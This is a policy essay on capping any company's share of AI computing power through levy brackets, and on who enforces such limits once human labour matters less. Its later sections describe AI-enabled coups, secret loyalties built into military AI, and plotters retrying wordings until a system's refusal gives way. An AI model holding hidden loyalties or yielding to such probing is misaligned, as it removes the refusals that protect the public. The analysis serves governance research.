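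Outsiders can already estimate both shares roughly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates AI chip use by five leading developers. Epoch AI also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. By the share formula, these five companies' computing power grew about 21 points a year faster than everyone else's. A regulator with access to sales records could make much better estimates.

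### Setting the brackets

Suppose a law sets the following drag according to a company's share of the world's AI computing power.

| Share | Drag (points a year) |
|---|---|
| Below 15% | 0 |
| 15% to 25% | 5 |
| 25% to 40% | 15 |
| Above 40% | 40 |

The drag applies to the company's whole capacity, including the part below 15%. Assume at first that nobody else receives what the company gives up. A leader with a growth gap of 10 points gains a net 5 points a year in the second bracket and stops at 25%, where the drag jumps to 15 points. A leader with a gap of 30 points stops at 40%, and for one with a gap of 50 points, the drag never gets large enough to stop it.

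| Growth gap (points a year) | Where the share stops | Time from a 10% share | Time without the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 17 years | 11 years |
| 30 | 40% | 8.7 years | 6 years |
| 50 | It does not stop | 8.4 years to reach 50% | 4.4 years |

Even the fastest of these leaders slows to a gain of 10 points a year above 40%, so it needs about 30 years to reach 90%, compared with 9 years without a limit.

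Income tax, by contrast, applies each rate only to the part of a person's income above a threshold. The same brackets would be far weaker if they worked that way. The leader with a 10-point gap would stop gaining share at 44%, and the one with a 30-point gap would never stop, since even a company that owned everything would lose less than 27 points.

Charging the whole amount creates a cliff, because the drag triples when a company's share goes from just under 25% to just over. The cliff encourages companies to stay below 25%, as the law intends, so it is a less serious flaw here than in an ordinary tax. However, companies near a threshold would have a strong reason to go to court over a tenth of a percentage point, so legislators might raise the drag gradually over the last two points before each threshold.

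No fixed top rate can stop every leader. The law could instead set the top drag at the previous year's growth gap plus 10 points. The regulator can calculate that gap from two years' shares and the drag that applied between them. A leader with a steady gap of 50 points would face a drag of 60 points, and its share would fall back to 40%. If growth sped up, the drag would rise a year later without a new law.

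Opponents will object that such a law punishes success and slows useful research, and it would certainly slow the leader's research. But the brackets limit only a company's share of the world's computing power, so if the world's total doubles in a year, a company held at 25% doubles its own. Developers below 15% lose nothing. The objection is strongest if the best research needs more than 40% of the world's capacity under one owner, though companies could still pool their capacity for such a project as long as no single partner controlled it. How much research the world loses also depends on whether someone else can use the capacity the leader gives up.

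### Choosing the burden

The most direct burden is a yearly levy. A drag of 5 points means giving up about 5% of capacity a year, 15 points means 14%, and 40 points means 33%. The law should require payment in chips or computing time, because a company that could pay in cash might borrow the money and keep building.

As with the tax in the yard-sale model, the levy is much stronger if rivals receive the capacity it takes from the leader. At a 40% share, a 40-point levy then has the effect of a 67-point drag. The schedule above would then stop a leader with a 50-point gap at a 40% share, and one with a 100-point gap at 60%. These figures assume that the recipients use the capacity as well as the leader did. Even if they don't, the world loses less research than if the machines stood idle.

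A forced sale moves capacity in one step. A company with 44% of the world's computing power has to sell about 9% of its capacity to get back to 40%. If it scrapped machines instead, it would have to scrap about 15% of its capacity, because the world total would fall too. The company gets paid, which owners will find fairer than a levy, but it could spend the money on new chips. So the law would have to stop it from adding capacity while it is at the threshold, and allow sales only to unconnected companies with a share below 15%.

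AI Now Institute's *Corporate Power* goes further than the earlier proposal to keep cloud providers out of AI services. Under its proposals, big technology companies might have to sell their cloud businesses, and chip designers might have to stop investing in AI developers. Even then, a company that only rented out computers could still come to own most of them.

Public equity stakes change who profits from a company's growth without limiting that growth. Suppose a company must give a public fund new shares equal to 3% of its existing ones for every year it spends in the 25–40% bracket. After ten years, the fund owns about 26% of the company. Korinek and Lockwood see such stakes as insurance because they pay modestly if AI stalls and well if it transforms the economy. The policy therefore doesn't depend on predicting which will happen.

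Korinek and Lockwood also discuss "Universal Basic Capital", in which citizens own shares in AI companies. If the shares carry votes, this spreads control as well as income, whereas a state fund gives ministers influence over the most powerful AI company. Neither arrangement holds the company back, so a stake can supplement a levy but cannot replace it.

Compulsory access would require the leader to sell competitors access to its best model on fair terms, or license its methods to them. The best-known precedent is a 1956 settlement that required the American telephone monopoly, the Bell System, to license its existing patents free of charge. In a 2020 study, Martin Watzinger and his colleagues found a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. Within telecommunications, Bell could still shut out competitors. The case is good evidence that forced sharing need not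 reduce innovation, but it suggests that sharing alone will not produce rivals in the leader's own market.

Vitalik Buterin wants governments to mandate the spread of know-how throughout the economy. They could require common technical standards, or ban contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. He also suggests a tax that depends on how closed a product is and falls to zero if the company shares the technology, for instance by making it open source.

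In the schedule above, the 15-point levy might fall to 8 points for a company that licensed its methods and to zero for one that published its model weights. The discount should depend on the newest system the company uses, even internally. Otherwise the company could publish last year's model and keep the current one secret. The discount should also end at a 40% share, because a company with most of the world's chips can run far more copies of a published model than anyone else.

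Spreading technology can also spread dangerous capabilities. CSIS describes the restricted April 2026 release of Mythos, an Anthropic model that could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems on its own. In June the US government barred foreigners from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. Nobody can recall a model's weights after publication, so a law requiring companies to publish every model would give any criminal permanent access to such abilities.

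Letting competitors use the model without releasing its weights avoids much of this danger. They would send requests to computers that hold the model, and the operator could refuse dangerous requests and trace abuse. But if the leader is the operator, it can also cut competitors off or read what they are working on. An independent host could run a copy for them under public supervision, though every extra copy gives thieves another target.

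Buterin's own answer is to speed up defensive technology so that more people can safely have powerful tools. For example, software companies could get a model like Mythos several months before anyone else and fix the flaws it finds. This is less convincing for biological weapons, because a software fix can reach millions of computers in a day, while a vaccine takes months to develop, make and distribute. Mandated diffusion should therefore exclude models that could help someone build such weapons. A levy in computing power would still work for the developers of those models, because it doesn't require them to share a model.

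### Setting the clock and closing the ways round

The next table shows what happens to the schedule, again without any transfer to rivals, if it takes effect late or if the leader evades it in one of two ways.

| Growth gap (points a year) | As designed | Two-year delay | A fifth of capacity hidden | Split into three, each counted separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stops at 25% | Swings between 23% and 27% | Stops at 31% | Stops at 75% |
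| 30 | Stops at 40% | Swings between 35% and 47% | Stops at 50% | Never stops |
| 50 | Reaches 50% after 8.4 years | After 4.7 years | After 5 years | After 4.4 years |

(Every leader starts at 10%. With the delay, the drag depends on the share two years earlier. A company that hides capacity pays only on what it reports, and the regulator knows the world total.)

The delay does little harm when the gap is 10 points. The share slightly overshoots the threshold, then falls too far because the high drag continues for two years after the company has shrunk. When the gap is 50 points, the leader would reach 50% four years later under the schedule without the delay, but the delay removes nearly all of that benefit.

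Existing laws vary in how quickly their duties apply. California's revenue test uses the previous calendar year, so a company can be above the threshold for months before the fullest duties apply. The Illinois law takes effect in January 2027, but many of its duties begin only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The AI Act's two-week notification deadline is a better model. A regulator could recalculate shares every quarter. A leader with a 25% share and a 50-point growth gap would reach about 27% in a quarter, compared with 35% in a year.

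Court cases could cause longer delays than paperwork, so the burden should apply while a company disputes its share. If the company wins, it should get its computing power back, with compensation. This is hard on a company that the regulator has misjudged, but a refund can largely correct that mistake, while two years of unrestrained growth are much harder to reverse.

Of the evasions in the table, splitting the company does the most damage and is the easiest to prevent. California's law already adds up the revenue of all companies under common control. That definition may be too narrow for data centres. The AI Now Institute describes how technology companies finance them through separate legal entities, which keeps the debt off their own balance sheets. If outside investors control such an entity and a technology company rents its entire data centre, the two might not count as affiliates.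 Counting the data centres a company uses, as well as those it owns, would close this gap.

Companies with different owners can also cooperate, just as Alcibiades and Nicias worked together to turn the ostracism vote against a third man. If two companies with 24% each agree to train a model together and keep it from everyone else, the law should treat them as one company with 48% for as long as the agreement lasts.

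Hiding chips is harder than hiding money, because only a few factories make advanced chips and data centres need a lot of electricity. Suppose each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. A site that draws 140 megawatts could run 100,000 chips, so an inspection would be justified if the owner reported only 80,000. The law could also let the state confiscate any unreported chips, so the penalty would grow with the number hidden.

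Inspections need staff, and the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 when its new powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. If Kumar and Manning's forecast is right, there will be three to nine models above the threshold for each staff member by the end of 2028. Brackets based on share need far fewer inspectors, since at most six companies can own more than 15% of anything at once.

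A company might also move its data centres abroad, or lose its lead to a foreign rival that faces no limit. Critics worry especially about Chinese developers and companies that take fewer precautions. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI computing power at the end of 2025. Even if one company owned all of that and grew 50 percentage points a year faster than everyone else, it would need about two years and five months to reach 15%. Capacity that an American leader transfers to American competitors also stays in the country.

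The objection would become stronger if a foreign company grew much larger. Legislators could prepare for this by suspending the top bracket automatically once a foreign company passes 15%. The same regulator would have to count every company's chips, because otherwise the leader would have an incentive to exaggerate its rival's progress. The law could also keep capacity away from careless companies by allowing only those that meet the frontier safety duties to receive it.

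Common brackets in several countries would work better than any national law. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), Finland and Norway are leading an effort to create an international monitor for AI safety. Another 20 countries have signed up, and the EU supports it. The United States opposes international regulation of this kind. Since the largest owners of AI computing power are American, other countries could apply the brackets to them only by withholding something they need, such as chip-making machines or access to a large market.

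## Who can enforce a limit when human labour matters less

A levy on computing power works only if somebody can make the largest AI company pay it. So far, the people who enforce limits have had leverage because powerful people needed their work.

In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp, a civil servant, chancellor of Germany. The army's leaders would not fight the rebels, and the elected government fled. But a general strike stopped the trains and cut off Berlin's water and electricity, senior officials ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank refused to give him money. He gave up after four days. Advanced AI might one day do the work that the strikers, officials and central bankers refused to do for Kapp.

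### Why rulers obey rules

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, Weingast (1997) treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. A ruler who commits an abuse can survive if some citizens tolerate it, but falls if everyone resists together.

Suppose a ruler takes 4 units of income a year from farmers and gives 1 of them to merchants. Resisting costs each group 1 unit and succeeds only if both take part. In the short run, the merchants do better by not resisting, so resistance fails. They have a reason to resist only if they expect the ruler to take from them next, because losing 4 units a year would soon outweigh the cost of helping the farmers now.

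The two groups also have to agree on what counts as an abuse. A constitution helps by defining abuse in advance. With a two-term limit, for example, everyone knows on which day to object. The rule is "self-enforcing" because the ruler expects that breaking it would unite the opposition.

*An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* adds that a self-enforcing constitution must reflect an exchange that benefits both rulers and citizens. AI threatens this condition, since a ruler who gets income and security from machines has less to gain from citizens. Such arrangements are fragile even without AI. A paper that Weingast co-wrote cites research showing that most new constitutions fail and that the median democracy lasts sixteen years.

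*The Administrative Foundations of Self-Enforcing Constitutions* points out that constitutional rules often have no effect, and argues that rulers are really constrained by the administrators who carry out their policies. Kapp's failure fits both theories, since workers and officials both refused to cooperate. But the theories differ on how soon AI would matter. If administrators are the main check, AI could remove that check early, because most of their work is office work.

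The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain democracy as a bargain under the threat of revolt. When the poor are able to revolt, the rich can promise to share their income, but they could break the promise once the threat has passed. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise believable. In the simplest version of the model, the rich receive a share θ (theta) of all income and a revolt destroys a share μ (mu). The poor receive 1 − θ if they do not revolt and 1 − μ if they do, so they gain from revolting when θ is larger than μ.

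That version assumes that a revolt always succeeds. If it succeeds with probability *p* and failed rebels end up with nothing, it pays when

*p* × (1 − μ) > 1 − θ

| Income share of the rich | Output that a revolt destroys | Chance of success that makes revolt worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | Above 75% |
| 90% | 20% | Above 12.5% |
| 90% | 95% | None |

AI could concentrate income so much that people would have reason to revolt even with a poor chance of winning. But an army of loyal machines might reduce that chance to almost zero. In the last row, the owners can disable the AI systems that produce most of the output, so the rebels would end up poorer than before even if they were sure to win.

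The historical evidence for the bargain is mixed. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen found in 2014 that European countries between 1820 and 1938 were more likely to extend the vote after revolutions elsewhere. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued in 2004 that many in Britain's elite wanted reform because a wider electorate would make politicians spend on public services instead of favours. If they are right, democracy depends less on the threat of revolt than the model implies.

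### Strikes, taxes, refusal and votes

AI can weaken a strike long before it can do everyone's job. Suppose a government can function as long as 60% of its usual work gets done, and that its AI systems never stop working.

| Share of the work that AI does | Share of human workers who must strike to stop the government |
|---|---|
| None | More than 40% |
| 30% | More than 57% |
| 50% | More than 80% |
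| 60% or more | No strike is large enough |

The table treats all work as interchangeable, which it isn't. A few hundred technicians who maintain data centres might have more leverage than a million office workers. But a government can buy off or replace a few hundred people much more easily than a million, and the technicians may not want what everyone else wants.

Taxpayers have leverage because governments need their money. English kings repeatedly had to call parliaments to raise taxes, and the parliaments demanded concessions in return. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that governments and companies that earn their money from AI will have less reason to invest in people. More than four-fifths of American federal revenue comes from personal income and payroll taxes. If a few AI companies paid most of that revenue instead, they would gain the leverage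 that workers lost, and could threaten to move or to withhold payment.

Soldiers and officials can refuse orders, and their refusal may be the most important check on power. Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups describes three ways around it. A head of state could deploy military AI systems that are openly loyal to him. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that the army believes are safe. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is exceptionally good at hacking, planning or designing weapons. 80,000 Hours notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough to take power because the plotters persuaded other units to stay out. Plotters with enough loyal military AI systems would need to persuade fewer people.

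Nobody has attempted a coup using military AI, so the report is a forecast. The plotters' systems would have to work on the first try, against other forces that may also have AI. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether one person or one supplier controls most of a country's military systems. The risk is much lower if the army, the navy and the police use systems from different developers with separate chains of command.

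Votes are only as strong as the other levers. A president who loses an election usually leaves because officials and soldiers would stop obeying.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose their influence without a coup. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. Each time an organisation replaces people with AI, it has a little less reason to care what people want. These losses of influence also reinforce one another. For example, a company that no longer needs workers can spend its profits on lobbying for weaker labour laws, and then on media that make the change look normal.

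In Weingast's theory, citizens coordinate best when a ruler crosses a clear line, so gradual replacement of human workers by AI would be hard to resist because it crosses no such line. An automatic trigger could create one. For example, a law could require a public vote before AI does more than 30% of the work in the police or the tax office. The threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, but everyone would know to object if the government exceeded it without a vote.

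### The comparison with oil states

Governments funded by oil are the closest precedent for governments funded by AI. In a 2001 study of 113 countries, the political scientist Michael Ross found that those most dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested that people who pay little tax demand less say over how the government spends money, and that oil also pays for the police and the army.

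Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this "resource curse" in 2011. They followed each country over time, in some cases back to 1800, instead of comparing countries with one another. They found no sign that growing dependence on oil or minerals made a country more authoritarian. Some oil states may have been authoritarian before they found oil. In 2014 Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied that oil had hindered democracy only since the 1970s, when many governments took over oil production from foreign companies.

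If Andersen and Ross are right, the risk depends mainly on whether the government receives the money directly. A state that owned its country's AI industry would be most at risk. If private companies kept the profits, the government would still need taxpayers, though perhaps only a few very large ones.

Norway stayed democratic after becoming rich from oil, but Norwegian women and men could all vote by 1913, more than fifty years before the country found its oil, and its economy still needed their work afterwards. Qatar is a closer match for an automated economy, because foreigners make up nearly 90% of the population and do most of the work. Qatari citizens have free health care and no income tax, which shows that people can live well without leverage over their ruler. But these benefits depend on the emir's willingness to provide them, because citizens cannot vote him out.

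### Reasons to expect institutions to hold

Many people expect elections and courts to survive, and pensioners show why they might. They do little paid work and receive a great deal of public money, yet politicians court them because they vote. Rich democracies have also been very stable. Adam Przeworski and his colleagues found in the 1990s that no democracy had collapsed in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. Most people, including most of the rich, would also lose if a tiny group took control.

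These arguments are reassuring about the next few years, but less so about an economy without workers, because every rich democracy so far has depended on its people's labour. Pensioners have not had to defend their votes alone, because a government that cancelled elections would also face workers, officials and soldiers who could refuse to cooperate.

In a December 2025 interview with Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, Zershaaneh Qureshi raised a related objection, that it was hard to see why people would let anyone take back voting rights that earlier generations had fought for. Hadshar agreed that countries like the United States would probably keep the vote. But she described a future in which political parties choose their candidates using biased AI from technology companies, the candidates compete to offer the largest handouts, and a few oligarchs decide foreign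 policy and investment. Her scenario is an illustration without direct evidence behind it, but it shows that counting elections would not be enough to tell whether voters still had power.

The argument about property has a different weakness, which is that secure property would protect people who owned a share of the AI economy but do little for anyone else. Courts might keep protecting property even if ordinary people lost their leverage, because owners need courts to settle disputes with one another, and a ruler who seizes one fortune frightens all the other owners. Eighteenth-century English courts protected property fairly well when only a small minority of adults could vote.

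In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect organisations to take decades to adopt AI fully, which would give institutions time to adapt. Slow adoption would help only if it were slow everywhere, because a president or company that adopted AI much faster than the courts did would gain power over them in the meantime.

### Rebuilding enforcement

If people can no longer limit power by refusing to cooperate, something else has to limit it. Every replacement can be disabled somehow, and it fails if the person it is meant to restrain has the power to disable it.

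| Replacement | What it does | Who could switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems that refuse unlawful orders | Replaces the refusal of soldiers and officials | Anyone who can retrain or replace the systems |
| Approval by several parties | Stops one person from acting alone | Whoever appoints the approvers or can reset their access |
| Independent audit | Looks for hidden loyalties and false reports | Whoever controls the auditors' jobs, budget or access |
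| Entrenchment | Makes a limit harder to repeal | A supermajority, or a ruler who controls the courts |
| AI tools for tax offices, courts and citizens | Helps enforcers keep up | The supplier, or the owner of the computers |

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors, proposes that developers design AI agents, especially those that work for governments, to refuse illegal orders. Otherwise the agents could become "AI henchmen" that do whatever their boss wants.

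Copies of one AI system tend to make the same choice, so they would be a weaker check on a plot than people who decide independently. Suppose a plot needs 100 officers, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9^100, or more than 99.99%. If 100 copies of a single AI system replace the officers, and all of them make the same choice, a 10% chance of refusal leaves the plot with a 90% chance of going ahead. Good training could make refusal far more likely than 10%. But a plotter with private access to a copy could try thousands of wordings until one worked, which no one could do with a human officer. This would be harder if the plot needed systems from several developers.

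The law also doesn't forbid everything that helps concentrate power. An AI system that followed the law would carry out mass surveillance wherever it was legal, and a ruler who controlled the legislature could legalise more of it. Developers would have to decide what a system does when the law is unclear and no court has ruled. Refusing every doubtful order could be disastrous in a war. It would be safer to give the system a short list of orders it must always refuse, such as using force to stop an election or to keep a president in office after a court has ordered him to leave.

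Military hardware could protect those refusals by running only versions of a system approved by several bodies, such as the defence ministry, a court and a legislative committee. Suppose any change needs approval from three of five officials, each with an independent 20% chance of being corrupt. The chance that at least three are corrupt is about 6%, compared with 20% for a single official. This advantage disappears if the same president appoints all five. The approvers also need to control the physical mechanism. American nuclear forces require two people to carry out a launch, but the president alone can order one.

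Auditors are easy to remove if they work for the people they audit. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate waste and abuse inside federal agencies, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A judge ruled in September that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate them. To protect auditors of AI systems, a law could pay them from a fixed fund, let a court appoint them, and automatically suspend a system if its operator shut them out. Hadshar supports auditing AI systems for secret loyalties but warns that audits could backfire. If audits stopped a company from planting secret loyalties while a president could still demand open loyalty, they might only change who seized power.

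Entrenching a limit on power works only while someone other than the people it restrains can enforce it. Entrenchment can also protect the people whose power should be limited, as when California's billionaires won a constitutional ban on wealth taxes.

AI could also strengthen the enforcers directly. A tax office could use it to compare the chips a company reports with its invoices, electricity bills and satellite images of its data centres. Courts could use it to review thousands of technical documents in days, which might shorten a competition case by years. Hadshar wants the best AI to be available to legislatures, courts and investigative journalists as well as the executive, and wants the public to have good tools for checking facts and making forecasts.

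But such tools make enforcers dependent on the companies that supply them. If a tax office uses the AI of a company it taxes, the company could withdraw the service or train the AI to miss certain things. Enforcers therefore need at least two suppliers and enough computers of their own to run a model without either. Open-weight models would make this easier.

### When the enforcer becomes the danger

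An agency that can restrain the most powerful AI company might become a dominant actor itself. The levy in the last section would take about a third of the computing power of any company with more than 40% of the world's AI computing power. If the company had 45%, the agency would collect about 15% of the world total in the first year. If the agency kept this computing power, it would have enough to be subject to the levy itself.

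The levy should therefore go straight to small competitors, and the agency should never be able to use it. More generally, an enforcer is less dangerous if it can stop things, for example by blocking chip deliveries or suspending a company's access to a data centre, but cannot direct AI systems. It could still demand favours for letting a delivery through. A fixed formula reduces this problem, because officials who cannot choose the size of the levy have less to offer in return for favours. One body could measure shares, a second collect the levy and a third hear appeals.

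The same concern applies to proposals for a single national or international AI project. Hadshar is sceptical of a new Manhattan Project and worries about any organisation that would bring all AI development together. She and the philosopher Will MacAskill prefer a model based on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation founded in 1964. Under their proposal, an international body would set the terms and hire several competing developers to do the work. No single developer would be indispensable, but the developers could collude. The body would also still need a way to make powerful states comply.

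*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) goes further and treats some advanced AI systems as a fourth power alongside people, the state and companies, with checks and balances among all four. But an AI system can't check a company that can retrain it at will, and should be counted as part of that company's power. Other countries might resist an enforcer that became a tyrant, but rival states haven't reliably checked even powers that rose slowly.

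### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the American government and the AI company Anthropic each claimed to be restraining the other. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the facts in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon then demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two.

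Defence secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He threatened to label the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the label. Anthropic is the only American company to have received the label, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

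Both sides had a serious argument. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, so a supplier's veto over military policy would also be unaccountable power. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that military decisions belong to the Pentagon. But he argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. If he is right about surveillance, a promise to use AI only lawfully would do little to protect citizens from it.

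The courts have disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin granted a temporary order against the government in March, 17 days after Anthropic sued. In August she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. In September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a parallel case under a different law. At the hearing in May, two of the judges had suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the supplier were enough to see a risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

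On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal in the California case was also unresolved in October.

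Anthropic's check on the state was weak from the start. Its restrictions existed only in a contract. It had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. It could refuse to sign a new contract, but this gave it little leverage while the Pentagon had other suppliers.

The state's check on Anthropic was much stronger, since the label threatened contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more. But Judge Lin found that the government used the label to punish criticism. The label also did nothing to limit the company's computing power or market share. The government's leverage might also shrink if one company pulled far ahead of its rivals. Even after the ban, officials were discussing work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos.

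Congress, rather than either side, could decide the underlying question by writing rules on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons into law. The rules would bind every supplier and defence secretary, and independent auditors could check the military's use of AI, which Anthropic could not do. The president could still veto the law, and a later Congress could repeal it.
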